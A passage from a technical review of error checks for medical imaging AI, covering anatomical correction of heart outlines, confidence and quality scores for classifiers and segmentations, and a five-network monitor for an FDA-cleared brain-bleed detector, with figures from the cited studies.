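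| Method | Impossible slices before | After | Dice before → after | Ejection-fraction error before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isensee (challenge winner) | 128 | 0 | 0.926 → 0.923 | 2.16 → 2.20 |
| Khened | 55 | 0 | 0.915 → 0.912 | 2.39 → 2.42 |
| Wolterink | 324 | 0 | 0.907 → 0.903 | 2.75 → 2.84 |
| ACNN (anatomy in training) | 139 | 0 | 0.892 → 0.889 | 2.46 → 2.50 |
| Yang | 572 | 0 | 0.800 → 0.752 | 6.22 → 9.10 |

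Correction reduced the share of slices with anatomically impossible outlines to zero, from between 5% and 53% depending on the method. The winning method had the highest Dice overlap of the eleven, but before correction it produced more than twice as many impossible slices as Khened's network.

The correction barely reduces accuracy for ten of the eleven methods. Painchaud and colleagues write that even inaccurate methods do not get worse overall, but their own results for Yang's method contradict this. Its Dice overlap fell by almost five points, and its average error in ejection fraction rose to 9.1 points. The ultrasound dataset groups patients by ejection fraction (at most 45%, at least 55%, or in between), so an error of that size is nearly as wide as the middle group. The largest distance between Yang's outlines and the expert's did fall, from 27.5 to 10.2 millimetres, presumably because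 the correction removed stray patches far from the heart.

Storing the four million points is worth the memory because it makes the corrected outlines more accurate. When the software replaced each faulty shape with the nearest of the 1,902 expert shapes, the Dice overlap of Wolterink's network dropped from 0.907 to 0.752. Using the nearest of the four million instead gave 0.887, and the halving search raised that to 0.903. A faster variant, trained to turn faulty outlines directly into good ones, needs no stored points, but it left 7 impossible slices in the challenge winner's results and 137 in Yang's.

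Ultrasound outlines needed less correction. Across 2,000 images, seven methods each produced between 10 and 101 impossible outlines. The correction removed all of them for six methods and left two for the seventh, an older technique that is not a neural network. The U-Net's impossible outlines fell from 84 to zero, but its ejection-fraction error rose slightly, from 5.4 to 5.7 points.

### What the guarantee covers

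The guarantee in the papers' titles is only that each corrected slice will satisfy the coded criteria, not that the outline will match the patient's heart. Painchaud and colleagues state this, and they show corrected outlines that look anatomically plausible but are no closer to the expert's outline than the faulty ones were. If the network has put the heart in the wrong place, the method finds the valid shape nearest to that misplaced outline.

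The two remaining ultrasound failures show that even the narrow guarantee depends on the earlier steps. In the published example, the network's outline was so poor that the alignment went wrong, leaving the corrected heart at right angles to the real one. The wall-thickness check then measured in the wrong direction and reported a fault. The claim in the 2020 paper's introduction that the method produces plausible shapes "under any circumstances" is therefore too strong.

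The ultrasound study by Leclerc and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how many wrong outlines such rules catch, because it counted both impossible outlines and outlines abnormally far from the expert's. Its rules used only two shape measures, one of them the square root of the circularity formula above. They flagged 71 of the smaller U-Net's 423 far-off outlines (17%) and 231 of the larger U-Net's 519 (45%). Withholding every flagged outline would have reduced the residual error from 21% to about 18% for the smaller network and from 26% to about 17% for the larger one. Painchaud's criteria are more numerous and may catch more, but most of the smaller network's bad outlines had shapes that were anatomically possible. Catching those requires an estimate of outline quality that does not rely on rules.

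The criteria also treat each image separately, so valid outlines can still jump from one video frame to the next. A follow-up from the same group, *Echocardiography Segmentation with Enforced Temporal Consistency* (2021), tracks seven measurements of the heart's shape through the video and smooths any that change too abruptly. This improved the accuracy of all five methods tested.

### Putting the anatomy into training

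An alternative is to train the network to respect anatomy so that it makes fewer impossible outlines. The anatomically constrained neural network (ACNN) in the table does this with its own autoencoder. Training penalizes the network when the latent vector of its outline is far from that of the expert's outline. It still produced impossible outlines on 139 slices, about 13%. Another entry, which builds in a map of where each part of the heart usually lies, produced them on 55, the same number as Khened's.

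Penalizing anatomically impossible shapes during training makes them less likely, but it does not check the outlines the network produces afterwards. A rule about the number of holes in an outline is also hard to turn into a penalty, because training relies on small adjustments that each change the penalty slightly, and the number of holes jumps from one to zero. A stage that runs after the network can apply such a rule directly.

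Recent results on simple constraints are discouraging. In *Evaluation of Anatomical Shape Priors in Deep Learning-Based Cardiac Multi-Compartment Segmentation*, Hudler, Thaler and Urschler (2026) added penalties for unusual volumes, shapes and positions to a network that outlines seven parts of the heart on CT. The network's Dice overlap was 90.85% without penalties, 90.85% with the volume penalty, 90.84% with the shape penalty and 88.98% with the position penalty. Hudler et al. suggest that the plain network had already learned the heart's general layout and that its remaining errors were mostly along the boundaries. However, they did not count impossible shapes, so the penalties could have reduced those without changing the overlap.

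Two newer methods come much closer to the results of Painchaud's corrector. *CNVAE* (Jiang, Le Folgoc and Angelini, 2026) tested them on the same MRI dataset with nine rules about holes, duplicates and contacts. Four standard networks satisfied all nine rules in 73.6% of cases on average, and a network trained with a shape penalty did so in 85.3%. The paper's first method, a more elaborate variational autoencoder that draws the outline directly from the scan, reached 99.2% with no significant loss of overlap. The second is a corrector that, like Painchaud's, sees only the outline. It reached 98.0% on outlines from networks like those used in its training. On outlines from an unfamiliar network, it raised the share that were valid from 27.6% to 89.9%. Both methods fall short of 100% because neither checks its output against the rules.

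The other method uses the rules to build a reward for training the network. In *Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Spatio-Temporal Echocardiography Segmentation*, Judge, Duchateau and colleagues (2025) started with a network trained on 579 ultrasound videos from Lyon and adapted it to more than 31,000 unlabelled videos from American clinics. They sorted its outlines into valid and invalid using ten anatomical rules and some rules on smoothness over time. They then trained a second network to recognise the faulty pixels, and rewarded the first for avoiding them. The adapted network's outlines were valid in every frame for 97.7% of 128 test videos, compared with 27.3% for a 3D U-Net without this training. Two methods that also learned from the unlabelled videos, but without the rules, reached 31.3% and 64.1%, so the rules probably account for much of the gain. Average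 Dice overlap also rose, from 92.2% to 94.0%.

The software also used the rules after training. When a video's outlines still broke a rule, which happened for 22 of the 128, the software ran extra training on that video alone. This raised the share of valid videos to 99.2% but took about 97 seconds per video instead of 1.3. In the experiments, a reward for placing the edges of the mitral valve correctly made the outlines more accurate but reduced the share of valid videos from 98.4% to 96.9%.

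Ullah and Kim (2025), in *DAM-Seg*, store typical heart patterns inside the network. They object that separate correction modules add complexity and need their own training. Aspe (2026), in *Anatomy-Aware 3D Mesh Refinement of Pericardium Segmentations on Computed Tomography*, corrects outlines of the sac around the heart after the network produces them, using the neighbouring organs as boundaries. This gives the correction some evidence about the particular patient, which Painchaud's method lacks.

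In 2020 the choice was between a network whose outlines often broke the anatomical rules and a corrector whose outlines almost never did. A network alone can now satisfy nearly all of the rules, so correcting every outline is less necessary. A test that takes little compute is still as useful as before for finding the few outlines that fail.

### Silent correction or a visible refusal

Painchaud and colleagues did not compare correcting an outline with withholding it. They argue for correction partly because a clinician who sees an absurd outline will doubt the measurements calculated from it, even when the fault hardly changes the numbers. Correction also has a practical advantage, because measuring a volume on MRI requires every slice, and the challenge winner's 128 faulty slices come to about 2.6 per patient. If the faults were spread evenly, a device that withheld the ejection fraction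 whenever a slice failed would give hardly anyone a result.

However, an absurd outline is useful evidence that the network failed, and silent correction removes that evidence. The clinician then sees a normal-looking heart and can't tell whether the correction filled a pinhole or hid a guess that was badly wrong. This could matter in practice, since Yang's method made the outlines satisfy all the anatomical rules but made the ejection fraction estimates less accurate.

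A device could correct small faults, mark the slices it has changed, and defer a case when the correction would alter the outline greatly. Judge and colleagues use a similar filter, but only to prepare training data. They correct invalid outlines with an autoencoder and discard any correction that overlaps poorly with the original, because the autoencoder cannot ensure that the corrected outline matches the image. The overlap is also easy to compute on a working device, but someone would have to test how well it predicts a bad correction.

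The argument for refusing an outline rather than correcting it is strongest when the anatomy is unusual but real. Some people are born with a hole in the wall between the two ventricles. In a slice through the hole, a correct outline shows the left ventricle touching the right, which breaks one of the 16 criteria. The corrector would erase the defect by replacing the outline with the nearest valid shape, which has an intact wall. A check that deferred the case would raise a false alarm, but a clinician would look at the scan. Painchaud and colleagues do not discuss congenital defects, and their thresholds prevent wrong corrections only for the kinds of disease in their training data.

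Acquired disease can also bring a heart's measurements close to the rules' limits. *CineMyoPS* (2025) notes that a heart attack often reshapes the left ventricle and thins its wall, and two of the rules measure wall thickness. Judge and colleagues report comparable results for patients with abnormally shaped left ventricles but give no separate figures. On the MRI dataset, 99.7% of the expert outlines satisfy the nine rules that Jiang and colleagues used, so false alarms should be rare among patients like those in the dataset. A children's heart clinic would see very different patients, so a manufacturer would need to test the rules there first or exclude such patients from the intended use.

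## Using confidence and quality scores to catch errors

Anatomical rules miss errors that are anatomically plausible, and they can't test a label such as "malignant", which has no shape. A validity check can use a confidence score to catch these errors. Labels are the simpler case because, unlike outlines, they can't be partly wrong.

### The softmax maximum

The softmax rescales a classifier's raw scores, one score z for each class:

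p(class i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)]

Suppose a model sorts breast ultrasound images into normal, benign tumour and malignant tumour, and gives one image the raw scores 0.1, 2.0 and 1.0. The exponentials of these scores are 1.11, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, about 11.21, gives softmax values of 0.10, 0.66 and 0.24. The model labels the image "benign", and the largest softmax value, 0.66, is its confidence score.

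The device can check a label by comparing its score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the device would defer this image to a clinician. A second image with raw scores of 0.1, 4.0 and 1.0 has a softmax maximum of 0.93, so its label would pass.

Developers usually use labelled images that were not used in training to find a threshold at which the residual error is acceptable. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a version with a statistical bound. The developer sets a target error rate and a small tolerated probability of exceeding it, and the procedure finds a threshold that satisfies both. The bound assumes that future images resemble the labelled ones, which is often untrue at a new hospital.

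### Four kinds of alternative

Researchers have looked for better scores than the softmax maximum. Monte Carlo dropout gives a set of softmax values for each of its repeated runs. The software averages them and takes the maximum of the averages, or their entropy:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. For the first ultrasound image it is 0.85, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. With only two classes, entropy and the highest softmax probability always rank cases by confidence in the same order.

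An ensemble replaces the repeated runs with several networks that developers train separately from different random starting points. Averaging their softmax values often gives a more accurate label as well as a new score, but developers have to train and run every network.

A third kind of score uses the features, the list of numbers the network computes from an image just before the final step. TrustScore, for example, uses the distance from the image to the nearest training image with the predicted label and the distance to the nearest one with any other label, and divides the second distance by the first. If the distances are 2 and 6, the score is 3, and the image is much closer to its predicted class than to any other. A score below 1 means the closest training image belongs to a class other than the predicted one.

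Developers can also train a model to predict the classifier's errors. ConfidNet is a small network that takes the classifier's features and predicts the softmax value the classifier gave to the correct class. If the tumour in the first ultrasound image is malignant, ConfidNet should output 0.24, much lower than the 0.66 the classifier gave to "benign". Training ConfidNet requires examples of the classifier's mistakes, but a well-trained classifier makes few on its own training images.

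### Nine scores on six medical datasets

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine scores, including the softmax maximum and examples of all four alternatives, on six datasets. Three contained 28-by-28-pixel images of colon tissue, kidney cells and abdominal organs. The other three contained larger images: breast ultrasound scans, chest X-rays with possible pneumonia, and retinal photographs of people with diabetes.

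They trained every network with dropout, even when the score did not use it. In some earlier comparisons, the softmax maximum came from a network trained without dropout, so any advantage of the dropout score could have come from the training.

None of the eight alternatives beat the softmax maximum consistently across the datasets. Retesting six of the nine scores with two other network designs gave the same result. Ensembles raised accuracy on the kidney cells from 66.3% to 68.2%, but were not consistently better at ranking their mistakes. TrustScore worked well on some datasets and badly on the kidney cells and the pneumonia X-rays. In those two datasets the classes overlapped more in feature space, which makes the nearest training image a poor guide.

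The scores distinguished correct from incorrect labels with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset, where 0.5 is chance. However, at a threshold that rejected 20% of correct labels, a very high share of errors still passed on most datasets.

Small differences between scores are hard to see in some of this data. The breast ultrasound set has 780 images, a fifth of them for testing, and the basic model labelled 74% of the test images correctly, which leaves only about 40 errors to detect. The results therefore show that no alternative is reliably better, but not that all the scores are equally good.

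### Tests on changed images

Bernhardt and colleagues mostly tested their models on images from the same source as the training data. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argued that tests of confidence scores should include the changes that make classifiers fail in practice. Their benchmark used mostly everyday photographs, with some wildlife-camera pictures and tissue slides. It covered three kinds of change: corrupted images (15 types at five strengths), unseen varieties of a known class, and entirely new classes. The softmax maximum again performed best overall.

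They measured performance with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. To calculate it, the software ranks the outputs by confidence, works out the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averages these rates. If four outputs in order of confidence are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is 0.146. Moving the wrong output to last place lowers the AURC to 0.063.

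Bernhardt and colleagues avoided AURC because a more accurate classifier has a lower AURC even if its confidence score is no better. Jaeger and colleagues prefer it to AUROC because a method that alters the classifier can add obvious mistakes, which are easy to detect, and so raise its AUROC while making the whole system worse. AURC suits a buyer comparing complete systems, while AUROC suits a developer choosing a confidence score for a fixed model. The softmax maximum did well on both measures, which makes the result more convincing.

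In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023) applied the AURC approach to four biomedical tasks. A silent failure is a wrong output with a high confidence score, so nothing warns the user. They tested on images corrupted with blur, noise, distortion and changes in brightness, and on whole clinics, laboratory batches or kinds of lesion held back from training. The table gives the AURC of the softmax maximum as a percentage.

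| Task | Same source | Corrupted images | New clinic or batch | Unseen kind of lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3 | 18.6 | 23.1 | not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49.3 |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3 | 55.6 | 32.4 | not tested |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7 | 8.2 | not tested | 12.1 |

No score reliably prevented silent failures. The softmax maximum averaged over dropout runs performed best overall, but its advantage was small. It lowered the AURC from 6.7 to 5.8 on ordinary lung nodules and from 15.3 to 14.9 on ordinary chest X-rays. On skin lesions, its figures were identical to those of the plain softmax maximum, which suggests that dropout barely changed that network's outputs.

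The 49.3% for unseen skin lesions is the most worrying figure, and the best of the nine scores only reduced it to 45.5%. Bungert and colleagues found that the benign lesions held back from training looked like the malignant lesions used in training, with rough skin and irregular shapes. An image that closely resembles the wrong class can get a high softmax value and lie near that class in feature space. Scores based on the same network share this failure, so choosing a different one may not help.

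A confidence score's success at one clinic also did not predict its success at another. A learned score by DeVries and Taylor beat all the others on skin images from a New York cancer centre but did poorly on images from a Barcelona hospital.

### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs

A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups outputs by score and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its accuracy, weighted by group size. Calibration is useful to a clinician who reads the score as a probability, but a threshold check depends mainly on wrong outputs scoring lower than correct ones.

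Bernhardt and colleagues use a simulation of two models that give identical labels to show that a poorly calibrated score can detect errors as well as a well-calibrated one. The first model's score equals its true probability p of being right. The second model's score is 0.9 + 0.1p, so it never falls below 0.9, even when p is near 0. The first has a calibration error of 0.02 and the second 0.45, yet both have an AUROC of 0.82 for detecting errors because both scores rank the cases in the same order. A threshold of 0.5 on the first score flags the same cases as a threshold of 0.95 on the second.

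The most common fix for poor calibration, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by one constant. For a yes-or-no finding this can't change the ranking, but it can still do harm if the threshold stays fixed. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) fitted the constant on chest X-rays from one hospital system and applied it to another's, using two networks and two findings. The average confidence of the wrong answers rose in all four combinations, in one case from 0.72 to 0.76. A device with a threshold of 0.8, for example, would then pass more wrong answers. They fitted the constant on only 202 images, so a larger set might have given a better value, though not necessarily one that suits the second hospital system.

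Calibration also tends to worsen when conditions change. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a systematic review, found a median calibration error of 0.08 on familiar data and 0.17 on changed data. Only 14 of its 78 studies reported how the error rate falls as coverage falls.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is another separate task, as the runway study by Dario and colleagues showed. Jaeger and colleagues object that the usual tests of out-of-distribution detection reward a method for rejecting unfamiliar images that the classifier labelled correctly and for accepting familiar images that it labelled incorrectly.

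### Image labels in the latest tests

The largest recent medical test supports the older results. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks of different designs on X-rays from one American hospital. They tested both networks at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The tests covered 303,768 decisions per network, each about one finding on one X-ray.

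Their main confidence score was the margin, the distance between the network's raw score and the threshold for reporting the finding. For yes-or-no findings, it works much like the softmax maximum. When the network reported a finding, the margin separated correct reports from incorrect ones with an AUROC of at most 0.685. It was the best single score in five of the six combinations of network and site. In the sixth, a score that measures whether the answer stays the same after small changes to the image did about equally well (0.616 against the margin's 0.607).

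An AUROC of that size is somewhat useful, but many false findings remain. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings reported by one network were false, and keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced that share to 42.1%.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested saliency maps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network. Manufacturers sometimes offer these as a safeguard, reasoning that a map centred outside the chest would reveal a mistake. Adding a measure of how strongly the map concentrated on the chest never improved error detection by more than 0.011 in AUROC. One network made slightly more errors on images with more concentrated maps at the training hospital, but fewer in Hanoi, so the rule learned at the training hospital made the check worse in Hanoi.

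Thresholds transferred poorly too. One network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42.4% at the training hospital to 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked the X-rays well. The thresholds were for reporting findings, but a threshold on a confidence score could fail in the same way, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases to set one.

A newer method may have improved slightly on the softmax maximum. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) reports that, in tests on everyday images, its score equalled or beat the softmax maximum on AUROC in 379 settings and never fell more than 0.0002 below it. The next best of seven competitors did so in 215 settings, and TrustScore in 17. The gains can be very small, averaging 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points across the changed datasets for two versions of one network. The version with the weaker softmax score gained more. These results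 come from the method's developers and do not cover medical images.

Dropout is also still useful. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy at 95% coverage on brain-tumour MRI, where a less computationally demanding learned confidence score had collapsed.

There is less evidence on labels for foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once on huge image collections and reuse for many tasks. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026) found that training on medical images generally reduced uncertainty and that temperature scaling did not remove the differences between models, but it studied calibration, not error detection. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) is more relevant to error detection. It found that, for the established uncertainty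 methods it compared, thresholds chosen on validation slides transferred poorly to one new set of slides, a problem also seen in older kinds of models.

### Three ways to estimate the quality of an outline

A network that outlines an organ outputs softmax values for each pixel, but a device that calculates a volume from the outline has to accept or reject it as a whole. The check therefore needs one score per outline, ideally one that correlates with its Dice overlap with the outline an expert would have drawn.

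Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, proposed estimating this overlap by using the new outline to outline other patients. The method needs a set of reference scans with expert outlines, and the model's training data will do. It has four steps:

1. The model outlines the organ on the new scan.
2. The software treats this outline as correct and builds a second outlining program from that single example.
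3. The second program outlines the organ on every reference scan, and the software calculates the Dice overlap with each expert outline.
4. The highest of these values becomes the estimate for the new outline.

In the simplest version, the second program is image registration, which bends the new scan until it matches a reference scan and carries the outline along. Suppose the new outline of a liver is good, and the overlaps on five reference scans are 0.35, 0.52, 0.61, 0.74 and 0.88. The estimate is the highest value, 0.88. If the outline had wrongly included part of the stomach, it should fit none of the five livers well, and the highest value might be 0.6.

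The method uses the maximum overlap because a program built from one patient will work only on similar patients. A low overlap with a very different liver is weak evidence about the outline's quality, so an average would penalise good outlines. However, if no reference patient resembles the new one, or if the registration fails, a good outline still gets a low estimate and the check raises a false alarm. Valindria and colleagues also tried a forest of decision trees and a small neural network as the second program. According to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), of the three, the trees and especially registration gave accurate estimates.

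Quality regression is more direct. Developers train a separate network to predict the Dice overlap from a scan and an outline. The network needs bad outlines as well as good ones for training, and developers disagree about where to get the bad ones. *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (2025) artificially damages expert outlines, because a predictor trained on one model's mistakes might learn only that model's error patterns. Valindria and colleagues had doubted whether artificial examples resemble real failures.

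An experiment in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026) supports the doubt. A software agent trained models to predict Dice scores, partly on artificially damaged outlines. The correlation between predicted and true rankings was 0.66 to 0.88 across all the validation outlines, but only 0.25 among competing outlines of the same scan. The models easily detected artificial damage but could not distinguish small improvements from small mistakes.

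The third approach measures agreement within an ensemble. Several networks outline the same scan, and the software averages the Dice overlap over every pair of outlines. An average of 0.95 indicates close agreement, while an average of 0.6 means at least some of the outlines must be wrong. The outlines can also come from repeated dropout runs of one network, which avoids training several.

### The benchmark of Zenk and colleagues

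*Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compares quality regression, agreement and several other scores on six datasets, five of which consist of three-dimensional scans.

| Dataset | Test images | Change from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours, single MRI slices | 1,565 | Artificial corruption |
| Brain tumours, MRI | 100 | More low-grade tumours |
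| Heart, MRI | 450 | Other makers' scanners |
| Prostate, MRI | 92 | Other hospitals |
| Covid-19 in the lungs, CT | 109 | Other hospitals |
| Kidney tumours, CT | 122 | None |

Each test set except the kidney one also contains some images without the change. Zenk and colleagues used AURC again, with 1 − Dice as the error of each outline, so they did not need to choose an overlap below which an outline counts as a failure.

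Agreement within an ensemble performed best overall, and agreement between dropout runs was a close second. Quality regression was often third but did much worse on the Covid and prostate datasets. The prostate training set had only 26 cases, which may be too few to train a predictor. On the kidney and Covid data, the best method's AURC was more than 0.1 lower than a simple baseline's. This means that, averaged over all thresholds, the outlines that pass would overlap with the expert's by about 0.1 more.

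That baseline averages the entropy over all the pixels of a scan, which is usually among the worst ways to turn pixel scores into one score, though it is the most obvious. If a mistake makes 2,000 pixels uncertain in a scan of a million, they are only 0.2% of the pixels being averaged. Pixels along the edge of any outline are also uncertain, because experts differ slightly about where the edge lies. A large, correctly outlined organ has a long edge, so it can get a higher uncertainty score than a small organ with a mistake.

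Zenk and colleagues tried several remedies. One leaves out a band of pixels around the edge, and another uses only the small block of the scan with the lowest confidence. A third trains a set of decision trees on five simple measurements, such as the size of the outline and its number of separate pieces. The trained versions helped on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate, and no remedy was best on every dataset. Agreement avoids most of the problem because it compares finished outlines. A one-pixel difference along the edge barely lowers the Dice overlap of a large organ, but a missing lobe lowers it a lot.

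Part of the ensemble's advantage comes from drawing better outlines, which also improves AURC. But it also ranked its own outlines better than a single network did on every dataset except the kidney tumours. The order of the methods changed little when Zenk and colleagues scored errors by the distance between outlines instead of by Dice, a score that could favour a method built on it.

An outline can be wrong even when the networks agree on it. In one kidney scan, the networks all outlined the same tissue outside the kidneys and a nonexistent extra kidney. The check would have passed this outline because agreement was high.

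The benchmark also included a check that measures how far a scan's features lie from those of the training scans. This check was the best at recognising unfamiliar scans on most datasets, but it was not among the best at finding bad outlines. Jaeger and colleagues had drawn the same distinction between recognising unfamiliar inputs and finding wrong labels.

### Outlines in the latest tests

Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, compared the two strongest older methods directly, since Zenk and colleagues had not tested reverse classification accuracy. They used 86 prostate scans from five sites and 320 images of the hippocampus, a small brain structure, from two sites. They also added two new scores that need only the scan and the finished outline, so they suit products whose internal workings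 are inaccessible.

Both new scores use the Mahalanobis distance,

distance = (e − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e − μ)

where e is a list of measurements for the new case, μ the average list for correctly outlined reference cases, and Σ a table of how the measurements vary together. A departure counts for more if the reference cases hardly vary in that respect. For the first score, the measurements describe only the outline's shape, such as its flatness, its largest diameter and how nearly spherical it is. This is close in spirit to anatomical rules, but the limits come from data and nobody has to write them. For the second, the software draws the outline over the scan in orange and passes the picture through DINOv3, a foundation model for general images. It then keeps the features from the part of the picture that the outline covers.

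Joham and colleagues measured how far each method's AURC was above that of a perfect ranking, so zero is ideal. Averaged over the individual sites and the two organs, the gap was 0.021 for reverse classification accuracy, 0.026 for the DINOv3 score, 0.027 for the shape score, and about the same for ensemble agreement. Ensemble agreement kept a small lead on the hippocampus, but the differences were mostly within the margin of error, so it is still a strong method but no longer clearly the best.

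The foundation model worked only when the software directed it to the outline. On the prostate scans, using features from the whole image gave a gap of 0.073. Using only features from the outlined region reduced the gap to 0.040, and also drawing the outline on the scan reduced it to 0.030. Two foundation models trained on medical images were not consistently better than the general one.

The study also casts some doubt on earlier rankings. Zenk and colleagues had ranked the scans from all sites together, as most researchers do. In Joham's prostate data, the average Dice overlap was 0.89 at one site and 0.18 at another, so a score that only separates the sites can look good. The whole-picture score did better with the sites pooled than within each site. Pooling suits a company that sorts scans from many hospitals, but a single hospital needs to know which of its own patients has the bad outline.

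Other recent studies suggest that error detection remains imperfect for newer models and produces many false alarms. *Context Matters* (2026) studied models that learn to outline a new structure from a few examples supplied with the scan, and trained a classifier to predict their failures. The classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.80 on four datasets. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), a check based on disagreement between programs discarded 26% to 35% of the outlines, depending on the formula. Whether the check saves work depends on how long a clinician takes to review and correct a rejected outline, compared with drawing one from scratch.

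*Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (2026) found that disagreement between networks revealed falsely marked tumour tissue better than missed tumour tissue. A likely reason is that networks that all overlook a faint lesion agree that the area is normal. This weakness matters in cancer scans because a reader can see and dismiss a false mark, but nothing on the screen draws attention to a lesion the software missed.

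## Second stages added to finished products: brain bleeds and mammograms

A hospital usually can't add dropout scores or a built-in ensemble to a finished detector, but it can add a second stage after it. Two well-developed examples use quite different evidence. The Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), from Stanford University, runs five other networks on the same scan and counts how many agree with the detector. Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow (CoDoC), from Google and Google DeepMind, works without the scan, using the detector's confidence score and past records of how often the detector and clinicians were right at similar scores.

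### Five networks that check a bleed detector

Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested EMM on an FDA-cleared product that checks CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. The product gives a yes-or-no answer and marks the suspicious slices, but gives no confidence score. Its maker has not disclosed its design or training data.

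EMM's five networks come from two standard families, ResNet and DenseNet, and differ in depth. Each starts with values learned from everyday photographs and adapted to three-dimensional scans. Fang and colleagues then trained each network separately on 18,370 head scans from a 2019 contest run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). About 41% of those scans showed a bleed. In training, each network received random blocks of 30 neighbouring slices. For a new scan, it processes overlapping blocks of 30 slices, averages its softmax values for "bleed", and classifies the scan as showing a bleed or not.

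The software then counts how many of the five answers match the product's answer. Carey's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* describes the result as a green, yellow or red signal.

| Product's answer | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | 0 agree |

Green means the radiologist can trust the answer more than usual, and yellow means about as much as usual. After a red signal, the radiologist might set the answer aside and read the scan conventionally. Fang and colleagues chose the thresholds using radiologists' advice and the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. They appear to have measured that accuracy on the test scans themselves, which would make the results look better than they should.

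### Results on 2,919 scans

The test scans came from Stanford, and 1,315 of the 2,919 showed a bleed. The published counts imply that the product missed 532 of these bleeds and reported 60 that were not there. Its sensitivity, the share of bleeds it found, was about 60%, well below the pooled 94.5% in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies. A detector this weak leaves far more errors for a monitor to catch, so the results may not carry over to a better detector.

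The next table shows how the signals sorted the product's answers. The green rows follow from the published counts. The yellow and red rows are approximate because they were calculated backward from the published gains and false-alarm rates.

| Product's answer | Signal | Scans | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | Green | 653 | 21 (3%) |
| Bleed | Yellow | 132 | 20 (15%) |
| Bleed | Red | 58 | 19 (33%) |
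| No bleed | Green | 964 | 117 (12%) |
| No bleed | Yellow | 988 | 315 (32%) |
| No bleed | Red | 124 | 100 (81%) |

The signals rank the answers by reliability, but red caught only about a fifth of the product's 592 errors. Most of the missed bleeds were marked yellow, a signal from which the radiologist learns nothing new. If only red counts as failing the check, coverage is 94% and residual error falls from 20% to about 17%. If yellow fails too, residual error falls to 8.5%, but coverage drops to 55% and the check rejects 36% of the correct answers.

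Nearly half of the test scans showed a bleed, far more than in ordinary work. Among 8,935 scans counted at Stanford, the share was 35% for in-patients, 9% for out-patients and 6.5% in the emergency department. Fang and colleagues therefore resampled the data to imitate shares of 30%, 15% and 5%. They assumed that a radiologist would correct every wrong answer that had a red signal. For "bleed" answers, this raised accuracy by 4.7%, 11% and 38% relative to the product alone at the three shares in turn, with false alarms at 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%. For "no bleed" answers, the gains were 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41%, with false alarms at 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%. They concluded that red signals on "bleed" answers are worthwhile in all three settings, but red signals on "no bleed" answers are worthwhile only when 30% of scans show a bleed.

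These percentages are hard to compare because the gains are relative to the product's accuracy on one type of answer, while the false-alarm rates appear to be shares of all scans. The results look different when converted to approximate counts per 1,000 scans.

| Scans with a bleed | Wrong "bleed" answers marked red | Correct "bleed" answers marked red | Missed bleeds marked red | Correct "no bleed" answers marked red | Missed bleeds not marked red |
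|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 | 98 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 | 49 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 16 |

At 5%, a radiologist who follows up the 18 red signals on "no bleed" answers finds four missed bleeds. Fang and colleagues consider this a poor tradeoff because the false alarms outnumber the corrections. But a second look takes minutes and a missed bleed can kill, so many hospitals would probably accept the false alarms.

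The estimated gain is for the product's answers, not for radiologists' diagnoses. A radiologist reads these scans anyway and would find some of the missed bleeds without a signal. The study did not measure how many of the product's errors the radiologist would also have made, so it does not show how much EMM would improve the final reading.

### How independent the five networks are

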